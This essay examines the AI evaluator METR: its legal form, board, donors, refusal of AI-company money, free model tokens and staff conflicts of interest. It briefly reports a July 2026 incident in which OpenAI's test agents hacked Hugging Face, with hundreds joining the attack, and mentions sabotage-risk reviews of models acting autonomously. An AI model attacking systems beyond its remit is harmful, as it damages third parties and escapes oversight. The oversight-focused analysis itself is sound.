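# METR's funding, governance and independence from AI companies

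## METR's legal form and board, and what independence means for an evaluator

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI systems and publishes its findings. Its researchers assess how much AI agents (systems that work through long computer tasks with little supervision) can do by themselves, whether they might act in ways nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and stop them. METR's stated concern is that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans, perhaps too quickly to respond once the danger was clear.

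Frontier AI companies are both the subjects of METR's work and important users of it. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and many developers have adopted safety policies that grew out of METR's idea of scaling up safeguards as tests show a model's capabilities rising. Governments also draw on METR, which works with the UK's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office on technical methods. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access close to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that Anthropic cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators should examine the material and share reasoned conclusions. Readers of those conclusions cannot check all the evidence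 and have to trust METR, so it matters how free METR is to displease the companies it assesses.

### From ARC Evals to a charity

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2022 to form the team, according to the Wikipedia article that PrivacyTools mirrors. ARC's head, Paul Christiano, had also run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He later served METR as a director and technical adviser, though METR's *Paul Christiano* page now describes him as no longer affiliated. ARC Evals announced on its blog that it planned to leave ARC within months, and later that its incubation was ending and it would become a standalone nonprofit. It took the name METR in December 2023.

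The legal entity, Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc, dates from about the same time. The donation site Every.org's page *METR* gives its tax number as EIN 99-1219864, and GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a profile that draws on the tax register, lists donations to it as tax-deductible since 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces figures from the charity's 2024 tax return, shows that the year's surplus and the year-end net assets were both $5,404,631, so the corporation apparently began the year with nothing on its books. Six of the twelve people in the pay table were also paid by a related organisation, presumably ARC during the handover, although the table does not identify it.

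METR is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US tax status for charitable, scientific and educational bodies that exempts them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Such a charity can have no owners. Nobody may take its surplus as profit, and it may pay its staff and directors only reasonable sums for real work. Its directors owe it legal duties of care and loyalty, which means among other things that they must put the charity's interest ahead of their own when they make decisions for it. A charity of METR's size must also file a Form 990 each year, a public return that lists its income, its spending, and the names and pay of its directors, officers and best-paid staff. The bar on owners is important for an evaluator because it means that METR has no shares and an AI company cannot buy it.

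Charitable status does not, however, stop an AI company from donating to a charity that assesses its products, or an AI company's employee from joining the charity's board. A charity of this type may also black out donors' names on the public copy of its tax return. The Internal Revenue Service enforces tax law, and no official checks whether METR's findings are right or whether METR softened them to keep a company friendly. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, but this is its own rule, and its board could presumably revoke it.

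### Directors, executives and advisers

The board's membership has to be pieced together. The most certain member is Emma Abele, whom METR's *Emma Abele* page describes as "Advisor and Board Member". She joined Barnes in March 2023, helped set METR up as a separate nonprofit and was once its executive director. She has been on leave since February 2025 but still advises.

Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer and before that a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, is also a director, according to social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which cites METR's team page. Dattani was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI, and a January 2026 paper he co-wrote gives his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up.

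The evidence that Barnes sits on METR's board is second-hand. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a commercial database for grant-seekers, lists Barnes, Abele and Dattani as the three board members. A board seat would not be unusual for a founder and chief executive. The 2024 tax return lists a fourth person, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, as an unpaid director. He is missing from Impala's list, so he may since have left.

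Barnes remains chief executive. LawZero's *Beth Barnes* page lists her earlier work at OpenAI and DeepMind but no title for her at LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, leads its dealings with governments and AI companies. Painter is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to its *Chris Painter* page. Stephanie Palla directs operations, and GiveRadar's profile lists Bhaskar Chaturvedi, who works in operations, as the corporation's secretary.

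METR does not explain on its website how it chooses directors, how long they serve, or whether it keeps any seats for outsiders. In American charities without voting members, the sitting directors usually elect the new ones. Charities report on Form 990 how many of their voting directors are independent, and the form's definition excludes any director whom the charity pays as an officer or employee. METR paid Barnes, Abele and Dattani between about $170,000 and $230,000 each in 2024, so none of them would have counted as independent that year, while Gleave probably would have. Abele and Dattani might count today, since one is on leave and the other has left his job. But both helped to run METR alongside Barnes, and a board of three people who built the organisation together is not much of a check on its management. The board looks more independent of the AI companies, because none of the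 four appears to hold a post at one.

### What "independent" can mean

People arguing about METR often conflate three kinds of independence. An evaluator is financially independent if its income and assets do not depend on the company it assesses. The people who do the work are personally independent if no job, shareholding, family tie or friendship could sway them. The evaluator is editorially independent if it alone decides what to conclude and what to publish.

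An organisation can easily have one kind of independence without another. For example, a hypothetical evaluator called Plumbline reviews the models of a hypothetical company called Corvid. Plumbline is funded by foundations that own no Corvid shares, charges Corvid nothing, and would lose no money if Corvid went bankrupt. Its accounts would show no conflict of interest, but the researcher who leads the review left Corvid last spring, shares a flat with the head of its safety team, and has told friends at Corvid that he would like to return.

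Plumbline's researcher may still write a scrupulous report, but he will not appear independent whatever he writes. Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if he is actually free from influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that he is. American auditors must be both. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, the test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgment. Appearance matters because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so the rules cover things people can inspect, such as shares, jobs and marriages.

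Much of the criticism of METR and its peers is of this second kind. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios article, that some outside evaluators had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. Critics can make that charge without pointing to a biased finding, and a clean record does not fully answer it. But appearance can be a harsh standard, because most of the people able to do the work have worked for, studied with or befriended somebody at an AI company. An evaluator that applied the standard strictly might have trouble hiring anyone competent.

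### Two published yardsticks

Evaluators first tried to set a written standard for independence in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. The standard came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to it, and a METR researcher was listed as a speaker at its public launch.

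SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard under five headings: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. To address conflicts of interest, it accepts no money that depends on its results, gives developers no organisational or financial control over its assessments, and discloses its funding and other potential conflicts. To preserve its freedom of analysis, it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up. A developer may see the report early and point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

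SecureBio also asks some for-profit firms to pay for the assessments it does for them, and considers this compatible with AEF-1. So the standard evidently allows an evaluator to take payment from the company under review, as long as the evaluator discloses it and the amount does not depend on the result. METR is stricter and does not accept company money.

The Forum put a shorter version into an open letter in September 2026, when several AI companies were calling for evaluators to work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) defines a "meaningfully independent" evaluator as one that keeps full editorial control and discloses and mitigates its potential conflicts. At a minimum, no frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, it has no other significant commercial business with such companies, and it takes no reward contingent on its findings.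 Anthropic's definition, a month later, overlaps with this one but adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is a demanding requirement for any evaluator that needs a company's models to do its job.

The Forum's rules are less thorough on personal ties. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies several gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that it can't deal with an evaluator who goes easy on a company today in order to be invited back. These are fair criticisms of the text, and Plumbline's researcher could pass AEF-1's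 checks because of more than one of these gaps. But the gaps don't show that anyone has exploited them, so they aren't enough to support Bak-Coleman's claim that the resulting evaluations are "captured".

The other standard, from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is more demanding. The paper proposes a full auditing regime in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information would verify the companies' safety and security claims. METR has ties to this paper too. Painter and two other METR staff are among its many co-authors, as is Dattani, though the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

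Brundage and colleagues base their recommendations on financial independence on the rules for financial auditing. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. An audit firm should not depend materially on one client. In other industries, the usual ceiling on one client's share of a firm's annual fees is 10 or 15 per cent, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier companies. The firm should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and its pay should never depend on the audit's result.

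The paper's recommendations on staff go well beyond what Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. It calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and audited companies, in either direction. Brundage and colleagues concede that the pool of experts is small and allow exceptions, which auditors should justify and disclose prominently. For instance, where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of an AI company could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but should not lead the audit. They do not resolve what to do about former employees who hold shares in a company that is still private and may be unable to sell them at short notice.

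The paper's passage on access is the most relevant to METR. Brundage and colleagues write that a ban on result-dependent pay is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Bak-Coleman raises the same objection, so the critic and the profession's advocates agree on this point. An evaluator funded by donations meets most of the financial demands almost automatically because it has no paying AI clients to lose, but it can still lose access. The paper's main remedy, a payment model that does not run through the audited company, would not remove that risk if the company could still decide whom to let in.

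Neither document is legally binding. Brundage and colleagues want governments to back an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Without such a body, an evaluator that falls short of either document's standards risks little beyond its reputation.

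## Financial independence: who pays METR, and what money it refuses

METR gets almost all its money from donations. On its 2024 tax return, the latest on ProPublica, it reported revenue of $13,639,155 and spending of $8,234,524. Impala lists the same figures, rounded, but labels them 2025. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of the revenue, and investment income supplied the other $36,120. METR entered zero for program services, the line where a charity reports what clients pay for its work. This is good evidence for its claim that AI companies don't pay it for assessments. It is weaker evidence that no company has ever donated, because the public figures combine all contributions without naming donors, so outsiders have to take METR's word for that.

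### The donors

The largest gift METR has announced came through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the nonprofit TED that collects money from wealthy donors for a few large projects each year. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, published in October 2024, the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. The initiative's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, but METR did not say in the announcement which of them paid for Canary.

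In 2025 METR received a much smaller grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives away part of his fortune. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* puts it at $548,000. Of this, $120,000 was an ordinary grant and $428,000 was a matching pledge, which usually pays out only as other donors give.

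METR names its other supporters without giving amounts or dates. They include foundations (among them Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts), people from the trading firm Jane Street, and individuals such as Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design software company Figma. The list also includes Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool many people's donations and choose where to send them, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks, under a contract that METR describes as a small part of its income. METR reported no fees for 2024, so the contract presumably began later.

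The few amounts that are public are easiest to judge against a year's spending:

| Gift | Amount | Share of METR's 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Audacious Project, for Canary (announced October 2024) | about $17 million | 206% |
| The same gift, if spread evenly over three years | about $5.7 million a year | 69% |
| Largest single grant of 2024, according to Impala | over $4.5 million | at least 55% |
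| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) | $548,000 | 7% |

The three-year spread is an assumption, but it is reasonable because The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets the project's goals for 2027. The rows may also overlap. Impala names three organisations that gave METR grants in 2024 (ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation) but does not list how much each gave. The last two mostly pass on other people's money, so the $4.5 million could originally have come from almost anyone, including a member of the Audacious Project.

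METR plainly depends on one philanthropic collective, the Audacious Project. It would depend on it less now than in 2024 because its plans have grown. METR was seeking around $5 million for each of three lines of research in 2026, and a third of the Audacious gift would cover 38 per cent of that $15 million. That share is several times the usual ceilings on how much of an accounting firm's income can come from one client, but those ceilings exist to stop clients from pressuring their auditors, and the Audacious Project is not a company that METR assesses. METR also finished 2024 with reserves worth about eight months of spending, so it could lose a large donor without having to replace it immediately.

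The missing amounts are a more serious weakness. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the equivalent page from a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists every gift of $70,000 or more with its date and, in all but one case, its size. The listed gifts from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, more than 95 per cent of the itemised total. Epoch AI is less selective than METR about its sources of money, since it works under contract for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and keeps some of its own funds in AI stocks. But readers can measure how much Epoch AI depends on its main donor, which they cannot do for METR.

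### The refusal rule

Besides refusing company money, METR states on its donation page, *Why donate?*, that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule has no exception for junior staff or small sums.

The rule was looser in 2025, when Barnes was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. For example, senior decision-makers could not give, and employees' gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding. That limit was generous, since half of METR's 2024 revenue would have been $6.8 million. Barnes acknowledged that such gifts created conflicting incentives, but said METR wanted the money because it had to hire researchers who could otherwise work at the AI companies, where pay was rising fast. Neither the donation page nor METR's funding statement gives a date for the change or indicates whether METR had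 accepted any employees' gifts before it.

METR tightened its rule when doing so meant turning away potentially large donations. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that many employees had already promised to give away much of their wealth. They are obvious potential donors to METR, since many of them care about the risks it studies, but METR now refuses their donations.

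The phrase "at the direction of" closes a loophole for donor-advised funds, through which wealthy Americans often give. Such a fund is an account at a charity, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The charity legally owns the money but normally sends it wherever the donor suggests. Without the phrase, an Anthropic engineer could have given to METR through such an account, because the gift would technically have come from the charity.

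The same engineer could still give to Longview Philanthropy, whose staff might then choose METR without direction from anyone at Anthropic. A former employee who still holds shares could give directly, and so could an outside investor. METR also recommends that most donors use the website Every.org, which bundles donations before passing them on, but it does not explain how it checks where those donors work. This hardly matters for small gifts, but pooled funds can make large ones.

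### Are free tokens a payment?

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. METR gets many of its tokens free and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It discloses the free tokens next to its statement that it takes no company funding.

The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the tokens METR takes from AI companies are a payment in kind. They are the main product the companies sell, so they are worth cash. METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, though he is sure it never would. He allows that refusing money while taking tokens may be ethically reasonable, but denies that it makes METR independent.

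METR defends accepting free model access by saying that it can't test a model without using it, and that it tells readers about the access. This defence works well for evaluations, because the access gives METR little benefit beyond the ability to run the tests. It works less well for research and engineering, where free access saves METR money it would otherwise spend. Barnes confirmed in 2025 that several companies gave METR continuing free access for research even when it had no particular evaluation under way, and she counted this too among METR's conflicting incentives.

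METR does not publish the value of the tokens, and its 2024 accounts probably don't show it, since the instructions for Form 990 tell charities to leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of their contributions. Gyges's "many millions" is plausible. METR lists 25 technical staff, and if each of them used $500 worth of tokens on 230 working days a year, the total would be about $2.9 million. That rate of use is hypothetical, but at that rate the tokens would be worth five times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant, and the AI companies would in effect be some of METR's larger supporters.

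Gyges is right that the tokens are a financial benefit to METR, at least where METR uses them for its own work. But he has not shown that METR would struggle without them. It could ask donors to cover the cost, as Epoch AI seems to have done. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026. METR would still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, but it would no longer be indebted to them for its everyday tools. Publishing the list price of the tokens each company provides would cost even less, and would let readers judge how large the benefit is.

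### Open Philanthropy and the money that went to RAND

Gyges's other financial objection concerns Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in AI safety. It began under the name Open Philanthropy as a vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. METR's list of supporters includes neither organisation, but the list is incomplete, since it ends with thanks to "many others".

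Open Philanthropy funded ARC, METR's former parent, and ARC gave METR a grant in 2024. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may well have helped to start METR, but nobody could say how much, because it had mixed with ARC's other funds. Gyges himself thinks METR has mostly ended its connection to Open Philanthropy.

But he also claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that the terms of Coefficient Giving's gift let RAND pass the money to only a few organisations, perhaps just METR, and calls the arrangement something like "a shell game". He concedes that he can't prove the gift came with any such understanding.

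If true, the claim is important, because $10 million is more than METR spent in all of 2024 and would make Coefficient Giving one of METR's largest funders, if not the largest. The public records are inconclusive. According to METR, the Audacious Project raised a single sum for both Canary partners, which leaves about $21 million for RAND after METR's $17 million. RAND had its own work to pay for. RAND's *Canary* describes the project as including biosecurity research, and METR's announcement describes RAND as concentrating on the misuse of AI. A $10 million gift to RAND for Canary could therefore have stayed at RAND.

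Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a separate gift of $6 million to RAND, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who put it into RAND's own policy centre. This makes it less likely that RAND was merely a conduit, but it does not show where a different $10 million went.

Gyges's claim about the transfer to METR is so far unconfirmed. RAND is also a charity, and American charities must list their larger grants to other US organisations on their tax returns, so a grant of this size should appear there unless RAND treated it as a contract. Impala's record of METR's 2024 grants does not include RAND, but Gyges may mean a later year. METR could also settle the question by naming the donors behind its $17 million.

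### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

Suppose that some of METR's money does come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main funders are Anthropic investors, and treats this as a reason to doubt METR's independence from the company. He does not spell out every step, but the argument needs something like the following:

1. METR relies on donors who own shares in Anthropic.
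2. These donors would lose a significant amount if the shares fell.
3. They would therefore like METR to go easy on Anthropic.
4. METR softens its findings, perhaps unconsciously, to keep their money.

METR appears from the public record to rely only modestly on such donors. Tallinn is the clearest case, and METR could carry on without him, since his 2025 grant was worth 7 per cent of its 2024 spending and less than 4 per cent of what it hoped to raise for 2026. Good Ventures would matter much more, but only if Gyges is right about the $10 million.

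The donors have real financial stakes in Anthropic. Its co-founder Dario Amodei approached Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's Russian-language article *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a second-hand source. If the shares now belong to a nonprofit, the couple can't pocket the gains, but the money available for their grants would still rise and fall with Anthropic's value. The same entry puts Moskovitz's fortune at about $17 billion in 2025, so the stake was only about 3 per cent of it. Anthropic's value has multiplied since, and the stake is probably worth several times as much today if the vehicle has kept it.

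It is less clear that these donors want leniency. Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that the training of more powerful AI "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A halt would presumably lower the value of his Anthropic shares more than any METR report could, so he does not seem to be choosing his opinions to protect his portfolio. Some of the worry remains, because a shareholder could sincerely want the whole industry to stop and still prefer, while it continues, that Anthropic look safer than OpenAI.

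The least supported part of the argument is that donors' wishes affect METR's findings. When Gyges discusses METR's money, he cites no conclusion that METR changed for a donor's sake and no donor who asked it to. That kind of influence would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence against it. But the argument is also too broad. Schmidt Sciences, which METR thanks by name, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who made his fortune running Google, and METR assesses Google too. If a donor's shares in an assessed company were enough to disqualify an evaluator, hardly anyone who made a fortune in technology could fund this work. A sensible standard would consider how much of the evaluator's budget such donors supply, which again requires knowing how much they gave.

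The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* is about Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that is funded by Coefficient Giving and investigated an OpenAI incident alongside METR. The article argues more broadly that as AI shareholders become the main source of new philanthropic money, the budget for scrutinising AI comes to depend on the price of AI shares, even if no one wants leniency towards AI companies. A crash would shrink that budget just as the need for scrutiny grew.

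In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger defends the organization's role. He argues that philanthropy can pay for safeguards before governments are ready to, that government AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. This is a good case for philanthropists paying for evaluators when nobody else would, but it does not answer the point about share prices. Berger also says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but he was answering a question about the rivalry between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he did not discuss his funders' Anthropic shares.

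Based on what METR has disclosed, it is less exposed than Redwood, whose $36 million came from a single Coefficient Giving grant, but that could change. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. If METR accepted a grant from it in a few years, much of the money might come from Anthropic's staff. The grant would still comply with METR's rule as long as Coefficient Giving's own employees had chosen METR.

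## Personal independence: staff ties to AI companies and the conflict-of-interest policy

METR can hardly avoid hiring people with ties to AI companies, even though it can refuse the companies' money. It therefore publishes a conflict-of-interest policy covering staff ties that could bias an assessment. In its short summary of the policy, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the assessment's report.

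### How METR decides what counts as a conflict

The policy includes a thought experiment, which Bak-Coleman quotes. METR's staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then imagine publishing all of it and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment". If so, METR presumably has to reduce the conflict, for instance by taking someone off the work (recusal), or keep the person on and tell readers about the conflict.

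Plumbline's researcher, who reviewed his former employer while sharing a flat with its head of safety, would fail this test. The same ties would matter much less if he had only checked the arithmetic in an appendix, so the test covers people's contributions as well as their ties. Plumbline could limit him to that smaller job, replace him, or leave him in charge and publicly disclose that he lives with the head of safety.

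The test is sensible, but METR has to apply it to itself. Someone who has worked with a colleague for years may struggle to see how that colleague's friendships look to a stranger. If METR wrongly decides that a tie is immaterial, readers may never learn of it, so they can't correct the mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission's general standard for auditors also relies on an informed outsider's view, but the commission adds outright bans. For example, an auditor may not own shares in a company she audits, and her husband may not sit on its board. METR does not say in its summary whether the full policy contains similar bans.

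Shares are the easiest tie to end because their owner can sell them. Barnes wrote in a forum comment that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work. Selling them went further than disclosure would have required and removed the conflict from owning them completely. Former Anthropic staff found it harder to sell their shares while the company was private. Now that the shares trade publicly, METR could reasonably require anyone who assesses Anthropic to sell theirs as soon as the terms of the public offering allow.

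Barnes was also tied to OpenAI by a general release she signed when she left the company, which included a clause against disparaging it. This was an awkward commitment for the head of an evaluator. She later took legal advice and came to believe the agreement was probably unenforceable, and in 2024 OpenAI announced that it was releasing most former employees from such clauses. Outsiders could not have discovered this tie if the people concerned had kept quiet.

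### Friends, offices and former employers

METR has acknowledged, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some AI company staff.

Constellation supports research on AI safety and policy, and runs weekly seminars and workshops, including one for industry professionals. It advertises its events with the slogan "Getting the right people in the same room" and quotes an Anthropic researcher on its website. The events benefit METR's researchers, who can hear about problems early from people who work on the models. But friendships also form there, and it is harder to write that a company's safety case is careless when the person who wrote it attends the same seminars.

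METR has rules about what its staff may tell people they know at AI companies. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which cover unreleased models, METR's relationships with AI companies and its funding. The rules are mainly meant to prevent leaks, whether in conversation or through METR's computer systems. They would stop a METR researcher from telling a friend at Anthropic about an OpenAI model, but they don't address any reluctance the researcher might have to embarrass that friend.

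Staff have also moved between METR, the companies and the funders. Barnes and Christiano both came from OpenAI. Curi reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Bak-Coleman describes similar careers across the wider field. His main example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, another evaluator. The METR figure he names is Dattani, whose other post was at Transluce rather than at an AI company.

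Some of these moves are more worrying than others. A researcher who left OpenAI years ago and has sold her shares has little to gain from a favorable report on the company. Someone who left Anthropic this summer may have friends on the team he would be assessing, or may have helped build the safeguards under review. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people like him, and METR could easily assign him to another company's models for a year or so.

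The influence of a possible future job is harder to detect, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Google DeepMind has a reason to be agreeable to the company now and may have told nobody. METR's best protection is to be a place where staff want to stay. It now advertises jobs on the old ARC Evals website, offering base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But base salary excludes shares, which have made many AI company employees rich.

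### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let a small outside team investigate. The team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR, which now lists him among its technical staff.

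The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August instead of the planned two, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free model access, equal to almost three-quarters of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to METR for 2025.

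OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise. They published the report on 26 August, after several rounds of comments and redactions from OpenAI.

Curi then reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, he was not helping to govern OpenAI's parent while his spouse investigated the company, and an auditor in the same position might well have complied with the ban on spouses who are directors.

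The reply is less convincing under METR's own test, which is broader than a ban on directorships. Axios covered Christiano's appointment on 9 September, two weeks after the report came out. Organisations seldom recruit a director that quickly, so he and OpenAI may have been talking while the investigators were still working or negotiating redactions. This is speculation, and the investigator may have known nothing of any talks. But a reasonable reader would want to know when any talks began, and in its reply METR says only that the investigation ended before the appointment started.

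The marriage was worth disclosing even without the board seat, because Christiano's earlier posts tied him to both OpenAI and METR. The report's opening pages describe the payment terms, the free credits and the redactions in detail, but they do not mention the marriage, and the table of contents lists no section on conflicts of interest. METR may have concluded that a spouse's old job was immaterial. But disclosing the marriage would have taken only one sentence, and the story three weeks later would then have contained much less news.

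There is little sign that the tie softened *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. It describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents joining an attack on another company, and it lists the weaknesses of its own evidence at length. But the agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. A friendly investigator could have helped OpenAI's leaders most on those subjects, so the report is little evidence of how the team would have handled them. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

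Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge being conscious that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Replacing all three investigators with people who had no ties to OpenAI would not have removed this pressure, because METR would still have needed good relations with the companies.

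### Would METR pass as an auditor?

Gyges thinks personal ties are the most serious reason to doubt METR. He writes that an accountant would generally be considered conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. It would also matter whether the managers who controlled her career had a similar history with the client's managers. If the same rules applied to METR's dealings with Anthropic, METR "would probably have to recuse itself".

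Auditing rules reach into private life. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two cases with the Securities and Exchange Commission. One of its partners had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief, and another had been romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer. The "strong social ties" that METR acknowledges would worry an audit firm's compliance department.

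But an audit firm can usually keep a client by moving the conflicted person to other work. It has to give up the audit only if the tie involves people it can't move, such as the managers in charge. Gyges's conclusion about METR as a whole therefore depends on its leaders' ties, and his evidence for those is weaker. He points to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanks Karnofsky by name in some of its early work, and some METR staff may have worked for him at Coefficient Giving. That is a fairly ordinary professional connection, much less close than sharing a house.

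METR has reviewed Karnofsky's work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three other main authors, concluded that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models autonomously taking harmful actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this conclusion but published twelve criticisms of the reasoning, three of which METR rated as significant. An earlier draft had contained twenty-three, six of them significant. METR attributes the shorter list, which a suspicious reader could see as a favour to a friend, to Anthropic having dealt with some of the problems. Some of the criticisms in the final version were also new.

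Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would fix the main weakness of METR's test, because someone outside METR would decide what a reasonable person would think. The firm could read the private details and publish only its conclusion, so METR's staff would not have to describe their friendships publicly.

Bak-Coleman objects to the whole network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity between them and their evaluators were called "Carboniferous Giving". He expects to hear that particular donors have given away their shares or that particular employees have sold theirs, but he thinks such replies don't answer his complaint. He is concerned with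 the structure and how it looks to the public, and on those grounds he thinks METR fails its own test.

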